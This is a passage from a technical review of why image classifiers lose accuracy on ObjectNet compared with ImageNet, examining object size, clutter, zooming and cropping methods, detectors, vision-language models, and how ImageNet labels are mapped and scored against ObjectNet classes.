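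These pictures contain no neighbouring objects that a classifier could name instead, and the objects are not in odd positions, but accuracy still depended on size. The team trained a ResNet-50 and a larger network on between 1.28 million and 13 million photographs, and found that accuracy became more even across sizes as the training set grew. The improvement was greatest for objects that covered 10 to 20% of the picture, which is the range the mug in the example falls in after a centre crop. Networks with only as much training data as those in the 2019 ObjectNet study were therefore particularly weak at recognising objects of about this size, even without clutter.

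Pasted objects differ somewhat from photographed ones because they can have unnatural edges, and their backgrounds are natural landscapes rather than rooms. The team averaged over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background and focused on differences between networks, which should be more reliable than the absolute scores. The results show that size matters, but they can't be used to calculate how many points it accounts for on ObjectNet.

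Cropping to a box also centers the object, and another part of SI-Score tests the effect of position. Networks were less accurate when the object was near the edge, partly because the edge cut some of it off. More training data reduced this weakness too.

The same team ran an experiment on ObjectNet itself that comes closer to separating size from clutter. They tested each network at eight input sizes from 64 to 768 pixels, always keeping the same proportion of the photograph. A larger input therefore shows the mug, the lamp and the table in more detail but removes none of them. The mug still takes up 12% of the area of the ResNet grid described above.

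Choosing the best input size significantly raised ObjectNet accuracy for most networks. Retraining them on centre-cropped ImageNet photographs, so that training and test sizes matched, often raised it substantially further but improved ImageNet accuracy only marginally. The gap between the two datasets must therefore have narrowed, and removing clutter cannot be the reason.

The paper shows the ObjectNet results only in charts, so it is hard to say how much the gap narrowed. The team also picked the best input size after seeing the ObjectNet scores, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a tester could expect in practice.

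Part of the benefit probably comes from extra detail rather than from a more familiar size. The team ran the same test on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs with a fixed size of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging these photographs adds no information, and the best input size was often the one used in training. The damage may have affected this result, though.

### Why some networks cope better with small objects

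Networks with similar designs can differ in how well they handle small objects. In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed in normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. One version used BatchNorm, which at test time relies on averages collected during training. The other used GroupNorm, which calculates new averages for each picture. The GroupNorm version was more accurate on small objects, while the BatchNorm version was more accurate on objects that covered at least 40% of the picture.

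This may help explain why boxes raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 points for the BiT networks, but by 10 to 15 points in Borji's comparison with the 2019 scores. BiT uses GroupNorm, while the standard ResNet-152 uses BatchNorm. If BiT handled small objects better, enlarging them would help it less. However, Yung and colleagues compared the two normalization methods only on ResNet-50 and did not determine whether the difference holds for larger networks and training sets.

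BiT could still improve on small objects. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the input size recommended for BiT was almost always the best one. The two exceptions were ObjectNet, where changing the image preparation helped considerably, and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them.

### How cluttered ObjectNet is

Barbu and colleagues thought ObjectNet was mostly uncluttered and Borji disagreed, but neither had counted the cluttered images. A later paper, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, nevertheless follows Borji in describing ObjectNet's scenes as cluttered, and cites Borji for the view that they are better suited to testing detection.

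Taesiri and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a model that searches a picture for any objects it is given by name, to count the objects in each picture. They gave it the names of 1,203 everyday objects and compared how many it found in ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, using only classes that the two datasets in each comparison share. They concluded that ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have more objects per picture than ImageNet.

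For ObjectNet, though, the difference seems to be tiny. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the counts in one dataset tend to be higher than those in the other, gave p-values of 0.018 and 0.037 for the detector's two confidence settings. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with thousands of photographs even a trivial difference can produce p-values that low. For ImageNet-A, the p-values have more than 200 zeros after the decimal point.

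ObjectNet's difference from ImageNet in object count could be small. If the team used all 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes and ImageNet's 50 validation photographs for each of 113 classes, a p-value of 0.018 would mean that a random ObjectNet photograph contains more objects than a random ImageNet photograph about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. With no difference, the figure would be 50%. Even with only 1,000 photographs from each dataset, it would be about 53% (own rough calculations).

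So Borji was probably right about the direction of the difference, but it looks too small to explain much of a 40-point gap. The count is also imperfect, because a detector can miss small objects, which may be the ones that fill a kitchen counter. It includes objects that ImageNet has no class for, which are less likely to lead a classifier to a wrong answer. It also covers the whole photograph, although the classifier may receive only the middle. The paper's text and table give different confidence settings, but this hardly matters when both results are so weak.

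The top-5 scores also suggest that clutter is not the main problem. If a network answers "lamp" for a photograph of a mug because a lamp is also in view, "mug" should usually still be among its first five answers. Clutter should therefore lower top-1 accuracy much more than top-5 accuracy, and removing it should raise top-1 accuracy more. But Barbu and colleagues found a gap of 40 to 45 points on both measures, and cropping to boxes raised BiT's top-5 accuracy by at least as much as its top-1 accuracy. In many photographs, the networks apparently did not recognise the object at all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ImageNet has many similar classes, and several names for the same lamp could fill most of the five places.

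### Removing the surroundings without enlarging the object

Taesiri and colleagues tested clutter more directly on ImageNet. They used the official bounding boxes to cover everything around the object, leaving its size unchanged. They also covered the object and left its surroundings visible. The table gives top-1 accuracy with the standard centre crop.

| Network | Whole photograph | Surroundings covered | Change in points (own calculation) | Object covered |
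|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 42.4% | −13.8 | 3.7% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 63.8% | −7.6 | 5.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 59.8% | −9.7 | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 68.0% | −7.7 | 6.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 67.5% | −8.3 | 9.7% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 74.5% | −0.6 | 9.5% |

Covering the object's surroundings made every network less accurate. Accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points for the five networks trained on ImageNet, but by less than 1 point for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. So on ImageNet, the surroundings help more than they distract. Some of the loss may come from the covered areas themselves, since networks rarely see such pictures in training.

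The result may not carry over to ObjectNet, where rooms were assigned at random and so give fewer useful clues, but the same method would work there. Covering everything outside Borji's boxes would measure how much nearby objects and the room matter, and then enlarging the boxed area would measure how much size matters. Zooming in on the middle of the photograph changes the surroundings and the object's size at once, as does cropping to a box.

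In a small experiment on COCO, Borji measured accuracy of 66.9% on whole photographs, 78% on bounding-box crops and 80.3% on cut-out objects. The 11-point gain from cropping could come from extra detail, the absence of neighbouring objects, or both. It cannot come from removing an unfamiliar object size, because he tested each network on the kind of picture it was trained on.

The step from boxes to cut-outs is more informative about the effect of surroundings. If the objects stayed the same size, only the background left inside the box changed. Removing it raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or about seven of the 300 test photographs, which could easily be chance (own calculation). Neighbouring objects that the box had already removed could still have a larger effect.

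### Object size in vision-language models

Small objects are still a problem for some newer models that combine images and text. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) tested such models on driving, aerial and underwater scenes. Their overall scores stayed below 60%, and the best models trailed humans by 15 to 24 points. The paper attributes this mainly to the few pixels that small objects occupy. But it did not compare small objects with the same objects at a larger size, so other difficulties of these scenes could also have lowered the scores.

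*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) varied size and clutter separately. Vision-language models convert a picture into a grid of tokens, each representing a small patch. The experiment measured how many tokens wide a target had to be for a model to find it half the time. Gemini 2.5 needed about 1.3 tokens, Qwen3-VL 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.35 and Gemma 4 0.31. The estimates for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were between 0.2 and 0.3, but these are extrapolations because the models still found about half of even the smallest targets. Recall, the share of targets found, rose gradually with size in every model.

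Adding clutter, in the form of as many as 640 grey segments per million pixels, did not clearly change any model's recall. Grey segments can hide a target or make it harder to pick out, but unlike lamps or plates, they don't give the model another object to name. The experiment therefore didn't test the error Borji was worried about, in which the model names a different object in the scene.

The number of tokens is also only part of the explanation. When Gemini 3.8 ran on a low setting that gave it the same grid as Gemini 2.5, its recall on the same pictures was still 58 points higher. Newer models evidently make better use of the same amount of visual information.

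An object that fills 5% of a square photograph is about 3 tokens wide even on a coarse 14-by-14 grid (own calculation). That is more than twice the width at which Gemini 2.5 found half of its targets, and over ten times the estimated width for GPT-5.6. Household objects in odd positions may be harder to recognise than the targets in this experiment, but size alone should rarely make the newest models fail on photographs like the one with the mug.

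## How much accuracy returns by zooming, without a box around the object?

Zooming raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet by 41 percentage points if the correct label is used to pick the best of 324 crops for each photograph. Methods that choose crops without the label gain at most about 3 points over the standard centre crop, among results reported with exact figures. Enlarging the middle of every photograph also helps networks trained on ImageNet, because most ObjectNet objects are near the centre, but it makes CLIP less accurate.

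### Trying 324 crops of each photograph

Taesiri and colleagues suspected that newer classifiers do better mainly because they find the right part of a picture, and less because they describe that part better. To test this, they gave the networks images that were already zoomed. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, keeping its proportions, with the short side between 10 and 1,024 pixels long. At each size they divided the photograph into a three-by-three grid and cut out a 224 by 224 pixel square centred on each cell, filling any area beyond the photograph's edge with black. This produced 36 × 9 = 324 crops per photograph, ranging from the whole picture shrunk and surrounded by black to a close-up of one corner.

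The network labels each crop separately, and a photograph counts as solved if its top guess is right for at least one crop. The share of solved photographs is the best-case zoom accuracy, which the paper calls "upper-bound accuracy".

The team also picked the 36 most useful crops for each network and dataset. A simple algorithm first chose the crop that led to the most correctly classified photographs, then the crop that added the most from those remaining, and so on. The table compares both results with the standard centre crop.

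| Network | Crops | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) | ObjectNet error rate ÷ ImageNet error rate (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 56.2% | 14.2% | 41.9 | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | 36 | 85.2% | 49.2% | 36.0 | 3.4 |
| AlexNet | 324 | 90.0% | 59.7% | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 39.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 36 | 94.5% | 69.6% | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 324 | 96.8% | 76.8% | 20.0 | 7.2 |
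| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 | 75.0% | 66.3% | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36 | 94.2% | 89.6% | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 324 | 96.8% | 93.1% | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The best crop closes half of ResNet-50's accuracy gap in percentage points and more than half of CLIP's, but the ratio of ObjectNet errors to ImageNet errors grows. With the standard crop, ResNet-50 gets 63.8% of ObjectNet photographs and 24.3% of ImageNet photographs wrong, so it fails 2.6 times as often on ObjectNet. With 324 crops, the error rates are 23.2% and 3.2%, and it fails 7.2 times as often.

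Zooming raises accuracy by 41 percentage points on ObjectNet and 21 on ImageNet, but it removes 64% of the errors on ObjectNet and 87% on ImageNet (own calculation). Once ImageNet accuracy is close to 100%, it can hardly rise, so any further gain on ObjectNet narrows the accuracy gap in percentage points. But if framing alone made ObjectNet harder, the best crop should make the two error rates similar. Taesiri and colleagues concluded that objects in unusual poses also require a network that is better at recognising what is in the crop.

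### Why best-case zoom accuracy is too generous

A photograph of a mug counts as solved if ResNet-50 predicts "mug" for one of its 324 crops, even if the other 323 predictions are wrong. A person using the network would not know which prediction to believe.

Random guessing also does well under this rule, reaching 100% on ObjectNet and 32.4% on ImageNet with 324 tries, according to the paper. These figures assume that the guesser never repeats a class, so 324 tries cover all of ObjectNet's classes but only a third of ImageNet's 1,000. If repeats were allowed, guessing would still solve about 94% of photographs with 113 classes and 28% with 1,000 (own calculation).

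ResNet-50's 76.8% on ObjectNet is below both the 100% and the 94%. This doesn't mean it is worse than a guesser on any single crop, because it often gives the same answer for different crops of a photograph and so makes far fewer different guesses. But some of its successes must be luck, and luck would help more on ObjectNet if the networks, too, chose among only 113 classes.

An experiment on ImageNet gives an idea of how much accuracy can rise just from trying many zooms. With the labelled object covered, picking the best zoom raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.2% to 30.3%. The surroundings hold some real clues, but zooming can't have helped the network see the object.

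Cropping to hand-drawn boxes, which frame the object closely, added 4 to 7 points for the BiT networks and 20 to 30 points in Borji's own runs, which started from unusually low scores. Zooming added more, 41 points for ResNet-50. A tight box is not always the best framing, but much of the difference probably comes from the many tries that zooming allows.

The scores for 36 crops depend less on luck. The paper's random guesser would correctly label 32% of ObjectNet photographs in 36 tries, compared with 69.6% for ResNet-50. However, the correct label is still used to choose which of the 36 crops counts.

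The crops contain some evidence about object size. Taesiri and colleagues found that 19.7% of ObjectNet photographs were solvable for ResNet-50 only when the short side was longer than 224 pixels, and 2.2% only when it was shorter. This comparison favours enlargement, because 26 of the 36 sizes are above 224 pixels and only nine are below (own count), and the standard centre crop, at 256 pixels, counts as enlarged. But the same rules applied to ImageNet, where only 7.6% of photographs depended on the larger sizes, which fits with ObjectNet's objects being smaller.

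### Most objects are near the middle

The team also calculated best-case zoom accuracy separately for each of the nine positions, using about 25 sizes per position on average. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 46.8% | 48.0% | 46.9% |
| Middle | 62.3% | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| Bottom | 48.4% | 49.8% | 48.6% |

On ObjectNet, zooming in on the centre gives accuracy 22.5 points higher than zooming in on the worst corner. On ImageNet, scored with revised labels that allow several per photograph, the nine zoom positions differ by only about 2 points. Taesiri and colleagues call the ObjectNet pattern a "center bias" and attribute it to the long, narrow format of phone photographs.

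The photo's shape affects how much of the object each crop includes. In the earlier example, a mug fills 5% of a 1080 by 1920 pixel photo. With the short side resized to 256 pixels, the photo is 455 pixels tall and the mug is 76 pixels wide. If the mug is exactly in the middle, the crops in the top row miss it by 2 or 3 pixels, but the crop to the left of the centre still includes more than four fifths of it because the photo is so narrow. Shrinking the photo to half that size can fit the whole mug into a top-row crop, but the mug is then only 38 pixels wide (own calculations). The table shows the same pattern, with moving the crop up or down lowering accuracy by about 20 points and moving it sideways by about 7.

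An average ImageNet object is much larger. In a square photo with the same short side, even a corner crop would show about two thirds of the object's width and height (own calculation), which is often enough to recognise it.

Barbu and colleagues seem to have been right that ObjectNet's objects are well centred. Zooming in on the centre and choosing only the crop size raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.2% to 69.3%, which is 33 of the 41 points it gains from all 324 crops. In most photographs, showing the object at the right size is apparently a bigger problem than finding it.

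Taesiri and colleagues considered this a weakness of the dataset. A network could score higher on ObjectNet by giving more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting any better at recognising objects in odd poses.

### Enlarging the middle of every photograph

If the object is usually in the middle, a tester can enlarge every photograph by the same amount and keep the central 224 by 224 pixels, without using a box or the label. The team tried 11 sizes for the short side, from 128 to 448 pixels, and compared them with the standard 256. With the short side at 448 pixels, the mug would be 134 pixels wide instead of 76 and would fill 36% of the network's input instead of 12% (own calculation).

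All five networks trained on ImageNet became more accurate on ObjectNet as the team zoomed in, up to a point. The paper shows these results in a chart, so the exact gains are hard to read. The same zoom should help less on ImageNet, where objects already fill more of the picture, but the accuracy gap between the two datasets narrows only by the difference between the two effects.

CLIP became less accurate whether Taesiri and colleagues enlarged or shrank the photographs. They suggest that CLIP already does something equivalent to zooming internally, so zooming in beforehand only removes useful background. They also cite earlier work in which CLIP had trouble with tightly cropped objects. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and they left open whether the cause lies in CLIP's image processing or its text processing.

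### Combining crops without knowing the answer

A network can also classify many crops of an image and combine the predictions. Taesiri and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with enlarged crops. One takes the prediction with the highest confidence on any crop, and the other averages the confidences over all crops. To avoid tuning the method on ObjectNet, they used the crops that had worked well on ImageNet. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet.

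| Network | Standard centre crop | Most confident answer | Average over crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.2% | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| VGG-16 | 28.3% | 27.0% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 27.6% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.9% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 60.2% | 58.1% |

According to the paper's main text, combining zoomed crops raises accuracy on ObjectNet, but averaging does so only for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 loses 2 points and CLIP loses 8. Even for ViT-B/32, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet doesn't narrow, because averaging adds 3.6 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on ObjectNet (own calculation). Many crops that help on ImageNet are off-centre, and in a tall phone photo such crops often miss the object.

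MEMO, a more elaborate method developed by other researchers, adjusts the network to each test photograph. It makes 16 altered copies of the photograph, averages the network's answers to them, and changes the network's weights slightly so that this average becomes more confident. It then runs the changed network on the original photograph. The standard version alters the copies with 13 kinds of operation, such as rotation and colour changes. Taesiri and colleagues replaced these with random zooms.

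With random zooms, MEMO raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.92% to 38.85%. Most of that gain comes from MEMO itself, which reached 38.38% with its original alterations instead of zooms, about half a point less. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 76.13% to 77.50%, so the gap between the two datasets shrank by only 1.6 points (own calculation). Two other versions of ResNet-50, trained with more heavily altered pictures, gained 1.8 and 2.8 points on ObjectNet.

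MEMO is also an awkward choice for this dataset, because it adjusts the network to the test photographs, which ObjectNet's licence forbids.

### Letting a detector choose the crop

Random and fixed crops often miss the object or cut it in half, and a detector can propose better ones. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, used OWLv2, a detector that can mark anything that looks like an object without being told what to search for. It scores each box by how likely it is to contain an object. The classifier labels each promising box, and the method keeps the label with the highest product of box score and classifier confidence. A combined version also runs the classifier on the whole photograph and uses that label if its weighted confidence is higher.

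The team tested ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, which was trained on ImageNet and is similar in size to ResNet-50, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with captions. Both had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Input | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Whole photograph | 82.4% | 25.7% | 56.7 |
| ConvNeXt | Centre crop | 82.9% | 37.5% | 45.4 |
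| ConvNeXt | Detector's crop | 82.2% | 39.3% | 43.0 |
| ConvNeXt | Combined | 83.4% | 37.9% | 45.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Whole photograph | 82.1% | 60.7% | 21.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Detector's crop | 77.2% | 59.4% | 17.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Combined | 82.4% | 64.0% | 18.4 |

An ordinary centre crop, which needs no detector, raises ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet by 11.8 points compared with using the whole photograph. Cropping with a detector raises it by 13.6 points, the figure Janouskova and colleagues emphasise, so the detector adds only 1.7 points over the centre crop. Retraining ConvNeXt on cropped objects made almost no further difference on ObjectNet.

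This result also helps explain why Borji's scores for whole photographs were 10 to 15 points below those from 2019. ConvNeXt's accuracy is 12 points lower on ObjectNet with the whole photograph than with the centre crop, but only half a point lower on ImageNet. The loss may differ for Borji's older networks, but 12 points is within the range of the gap.

For SigLIP 2, the detector's crops lower accuracy on both datasets, but they reduce the gap by 3.7 points because accuracy falls more on ImageNet. Combining the predictions from the crop and the whole image raises accuracy by 3.3 points on ObjectNet and 0.3 on ImageNet, although the authors note that combining two predictions tends to help in any case. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 does worse on close-ups alone. It benefits from a close-up only if it can also use the whole scene.

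Janouskova and colleagues say that their method is limited mainly by the detector's mistakes in finding the right object, and that these mistakes prevented any gain for very large networks trained on labelled photographs.

Some newer models process a picture as a series of small glimpses. *FoAViS* (2026) learns where to look next and reaches 68.5% on ImageNet with four glimpses, using about a third as many pixels as the full 224 by 224 picture. *CanViT* (2026) keeps the method for combining glimpses separate from the method for choosing them, so it works with different ways of choosing. Their main tests use ImageNet and ADE20K, a dataset for labelling the parts of a scene, so it remains open whether learned glimpses would do better than a centre crop on ObjectNet.

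### How object detectors do on ObjectNet

Detectors can also name the objects they find, so they don't need a separate classifier. In *Complementary datasets to COCO*, Borji tested two detectors on ObjectNet_D, his set of 5,875 photographs from the classes that ObjectNet shares with COCO, with one box per photograph. Both detectors were trained on COCO, whose scenes contain many small objects.

EfficientDet's average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet_D, and DetectoRS's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Training on crowded scenes evidently did not prevent these drops. Borji attributes them partly to odd viewpoints and backgrounds.

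But the scoring probably exaggerates it. Because ObjectNet_D has only one box per photograph, a bottle that a detector correctly finds beside the labelled mug counts as a false alarm. Where Borji drew one box around several chairs, a detector that marks each chair separately may get no credit. Some class matches are also loose, such as COCO's "suitcase" with ObjectNet's "briefcase" and COCO's "dining table" with ObjectNet's "coffee table".

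COCO counts any object above 96 by 96 pixels as large. The mug that fills only 5% of a phone photo is 322 pixels wide, so it counts as large, and so do almost all the objects in ObjectNet_D. On large objects alone, EfficientDet scores 24.7 on ObjectNet_D and 64.8 on COCO, but these scores don't measure how well the detectors would do on objects that fill most of the picture.

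## How are ImageNet's labels matched to ObjectNet's classes, and what difference does it make?

A mapping file lists which ImageNet labels count as correct for each of the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet. It accepts a single label for 104 classes and two or three labels for the other nine. The method of combining the labels of those nine classes can raise ObjectNet accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, and probably by much less. It may matter more whether a network can answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes or only with those that have an ObjectNet counterpart. Some ObjectNet classes, such as French presses, have no good counterpart in ImageNet, which may lower accuracy by another 2 to 3 points.

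### What the mapping file contains

Borji's repository, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations*, includes a copy of the mapping file. Many entries are simple. The network has to predict "banana" for a banana and "hammer" for a hammer. But ImageNet has no general class for chairs, only classes for particular kinds. The nine classes below have more than one accepted label.

| ObjectNet class | Accepted ImageNet labels | Photographs |
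|---|---|---|
| Chair | barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair | 220 |
| Pen | ballpoint, quill, fountain pen | 189 |
| Skirt | hoopskirt, miniskirt, overskirt | 110 |
| Bicycle | mountain bike, bicycle-built-for-two | 147 |
| Alarm clock | analog clock, digital clock | 144 |
| Helmet | football helmet, crash helmet | 142 |
| Tie | bow tie, Windsor tie | 131 |
| Wheel | car wheel, paddlewheel | 122 |
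| Still camera | Polaroid camera, reflex camera | 108 |

These classes have 1,313 photographs, or 7% of the 18,574 in the overlap classes. In total, the file uses 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels (own calculations).

Even three ImageNet labels may not cover an ObjectNet class. An ordinary dining chair doesn't fit any of the chair labels, which are barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair. Similarly, a city bicycle is neither a mountain bike nor a tandem, and a knee-length skirt fits none of the three skirt labels. The workers who took the photographs had no reason to choose the kinds of object that ImageNet includes.

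Many of the 104 classes with one accepted label have an exact counterpart, but by a rough count at least 13 do not.

| ObjectNet class | Only accepted ImageNet label | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bread loaf | French loaf | 221 |
| Butcher's knife | cleaver | 195 |
| Stuffed animal | teddy bear | 191 |
| Basket | shopping basket | 181 |
| Dress shoe (men) | loafer | 168 |
| Sweater | sweatshirt | 161 |
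| Watch | digital watch | 158 |
| Winter glove | mitten | 144 |
| Weight (exercise) | dumbbell | 142 |
| Pop can | pop bottle | 141 |
| Bench | park bench | 132 |
| Dress | gown | 113 |
| French press | espresso maker | 107 |

These 13 classes account for another 2,054 photographs, or 11% of the total (own calculation). In some cases the ImageNet label covers only part of the ObjectNet class, as with digital watches. In others it names a different object, such as a bottle for a can or a mitten for a glove. The mismatch lowers only the ObjectNet score, because ImageNet's organisers collected photographs to fit their own labels. Any accuracy lost in this way therefore adds to the gap.

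The file also leaves out some labels that fit. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", but only "laptop" counts as correct for ObjectNet's 153 open laptops. ImageNet also has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but the file lists only "sunglasses". Such overlaps cause problems within ImageNet too. *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (2026), a project that automatically gives ImageNet photographs several labels, discusses ambiguous class definitions and proposes two ways to reduce the label noise.

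Choosing the 113 classes also involved judgement. They exclude ObjectNet's boots, hats, handbags and hair clips, although ImageNet has "cowboy boot", "cowboy hat", "purse" and "hair slide". They also exclude coffee machines, which seem a better match for "espresso maker" than French presses are.

### How the scoring rules work

To score a network's output, a tester also has to make two choices that the mapping file doesn't specify, namely how to combine several accepted labels and which other answers to compare them with.

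Let p(k) be the share that the network assigns to ImageNet class k, and let M(c) be the set of labels accepted for ObjectNet class c. The score s(c) of class c is either the largest of the accepted shares or their sum:

Best label: s(c) = max p(k), over all k in M(c)

Sum: s(c) = Σ p(k), over all k in M(c)

The network's answer is correct if the right class scores higher than every other class included in the comparison. 113-way scoring includes only the 113 overlap classes. 1,000-way scoring also includes the 875 ImageNet classes without an ObjectNet counterpart, each with its own score. The simplest rule, which accepts the network's top guess if it is any of the labels listed for the right class, is the same as best-label scoring with all 1,000 classes.

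Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a chair and assigns these invented probabilities: 0.22 to "folding chair", 0.18 to "rocking chair", 0.05 to "barber chair" and 0.30 to "studio couch". The remaining 0.25 is spread so that no other overlap class gets more than 0.05 in total.

| Rule | Score for chair | Strongest competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best label, 1,000-way | 0.22 | Studio couch, 0.30 | Wrong |
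| Sum, 1,000-way | 0.45 | Studio couch, 0.30 | Right |
| Best label, 113-way | 0.22 | At most 0.05 | Right |
| Sum, 113-way | 0.45 | At most 0.05 | Right |

The same output is wrong under one rule and right under the other three. Summing helps because the network gives chairs a fairly high total probability but splits it among several kinds of chair. Narrowing the choice helps because it removes "studio couch", which has no ObjectNet counterpart.

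If the 0.30 had gone to "pillow", which is an overlap class, the best-label rule would give the wrong answer whether or not the choice was narrowed, while the sum would still give the right one.

Summing can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it favors classes with several labels whatever the photograph shows. If the photograph with those numbers actually showed a pillow, the best-label rule would give the correct answer, "pillow", at 0.30, but the sum rule would give "chair" at 0.45.

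When all 1,000 classes are included, the two rules can disagree only if no single label gets more than half of the total probability. A very confident network will therefore score almost the same under both. The sum rule also needs probabilities that add up to one, while the best-label rule works equally well on a network's raw scores because softmax does not change their order.

Top-5 accuracy raises a similar problem. Borji points out that ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier can guess all five and be almost certain to include the right one. For a chair in ObjectNet, "folding chair", "rocking chair" and "barber chair" can take up three of the five guesses. Merging them into one class before ranking the answers frees two guesses for other objects.

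### How much the choice of rule can change the score

Summing can correct errors only in photographs of the nine classes with several labels. For any other class, a score higher than the sums would also be higher than the individual labels. Summing could therefore raise ObjectNet accuracy by at most 7 points, and only if every photograph of those nine classes went from wrong to right. If it corrected one in ten of them and caused no errors elsewhere, accuracy would rise by 0.7 points (own calculations).

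For a fair comparison, the same labels need to be merged on ImageNet. If a network calls a folding chair a rocking chair, the answer counts as wrong on ImageNet but correct on ObjectNet. Merging the three chair classes on ImageNet would remove this difference. Merging all nine groups could affect a larger share of the photographs on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, because 21 of the 125 ImageNet classes in the mapping file belong to these groups. With 50 validation photographs per class, that is 1,050 out of 6,250, or 17% (own calculation). If a tester merges labels only on ObjectNet, the accuracy gap looks slightly too small.

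Narrowing the choice from 1,000 classes to 113 can affect photographs of every class. It can only raise ObjectNet accuracy or leave it unchanged, because if the correct class has the highest score among the 1,000, it also has the highest score among the 113.

Accuracy probably rises when a network's predictions are limited to the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, partly because Barbu and colleagues left out objects that are hard to move. ImageNet's refrigerators, stoves, bookcases, washbasins and dining tables therefore have no ObjectNet counterpart, but they can still appear in the background, since workers took their photographs in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. If a network's top prediction for a photograph of a mug is the refrigerator behind it, the answer is wrong under 1,000-way scoring. Under 113-way scoring, "refrigerator" is not an option, and the answer is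 right if "coffee mug" ranks next. This hides some of the errors that clutter causes.

Narrowing the choice of labels also removes many near-synonyms. Barbu and colleagues chose ObjectNet classes that were "not too similar to one another", while ImageNet has "coffeepot", "water jug" and "whiskey jug" alongside "pitcher". None of those three is an accepted label for any ObjectNet class, so a network limited to accepted labels can't mislabel a pitcher as one of them.

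Which version is better depends on the purpose of the test. The 1,000-way version measures how often the network's actual output is right, while the 113-way version measures how well the network can tell the overlap classes apart when the object belongs to one of them. Either is reasonable if the tester uses the same version for ImageNet. Using the 113-way version only for ObjectNet makes the accuracy gap look too small.

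### Which rules the studies used

Barbu and colleagues do not state how they handled classes with several labels, or whether their networks could choose among all 1,000 classes.

Borji's code uses the simplest rule, which is to check whether the network's first guess among all 1,000 classes, or any of its first five for top-5 accuracy, is on the list for the object. The code counts a guess as correct if the name of the ImageNet class appears anywhere in the object's entry in the mapping file. This works for "folding chair", but short names can also appear inside longer ones, so the code accepts "bee" for a beer bottle, "eel" for a wheel, "tick" for a lipstick and "safe" for a safety pin.

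Most of these accidental matches are harmless, because networks will rarely mistake a wheel for an eel. In the four more plausible cases, the code accepts "cup" for measuring cups, "plate" for plate racks, "espresso" for French presses and "sunglass" for sunglasses. The last match happens to make up for the label missing from the file. These four classes have 502 photographs, 2.7% of the total, so even in the worst case the effect is small (own calculation). The accidental matches also apply equally to whole photographs and to boxes, so they can hardly explain the 20 to 30 points that Borji gained by cropping.

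Janouskova and colleagues also used all 1,000 classes, but Taesiri and colleagues probably used the shorter list of 113. Their random guesser gets 31.85% of ObjectNet photographs right in 36 tries, which is almost exactly 36 divided by 113. Their text gives the number of classes as 313, ObjectNet's full set, but the guesser would then score only 11.5%, and with 1,000 classes only 3.6% (own calculations). They therefore calculated the guesser's score with 113 classes, which suggests that they scored the networks the same way.

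The networks' results fit this interpretation. ResNet-50 scored 36.2% on ObjectNet, 7 points above the 2019 score for ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 is larger and does better on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt that Janouskova and colleagues tested is about 7 points better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but with a centre crop it scored 37.5% on ObjectNet, only 1 point higher.

Both comparisons would make more sense if ResNet-50 had only 113 classes to choose from. The scoring alone could plausibly account for a difference of several points, but image preparation and different network versions could also contribute. If Taesiri and colleagues did use the shorter list for ObjectNet, the 40-point gap they found for ResNet-50 is an underestimate, because ImageNet's standard scoring allows all 1,000 classes as answers.

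A direct test would take little computation, because scoring happens after the network has run. A tester can save the network's 1,000 outputs for each photograph and apply every scoring rule to them. Borji's script for damaged pictures saves only the top five guesses, which is often too few for 113-way scoring. It also divides the raw scores by their total instead of applying softmax, so the saved values are not valid probabilities and the sum rule does not work on them.

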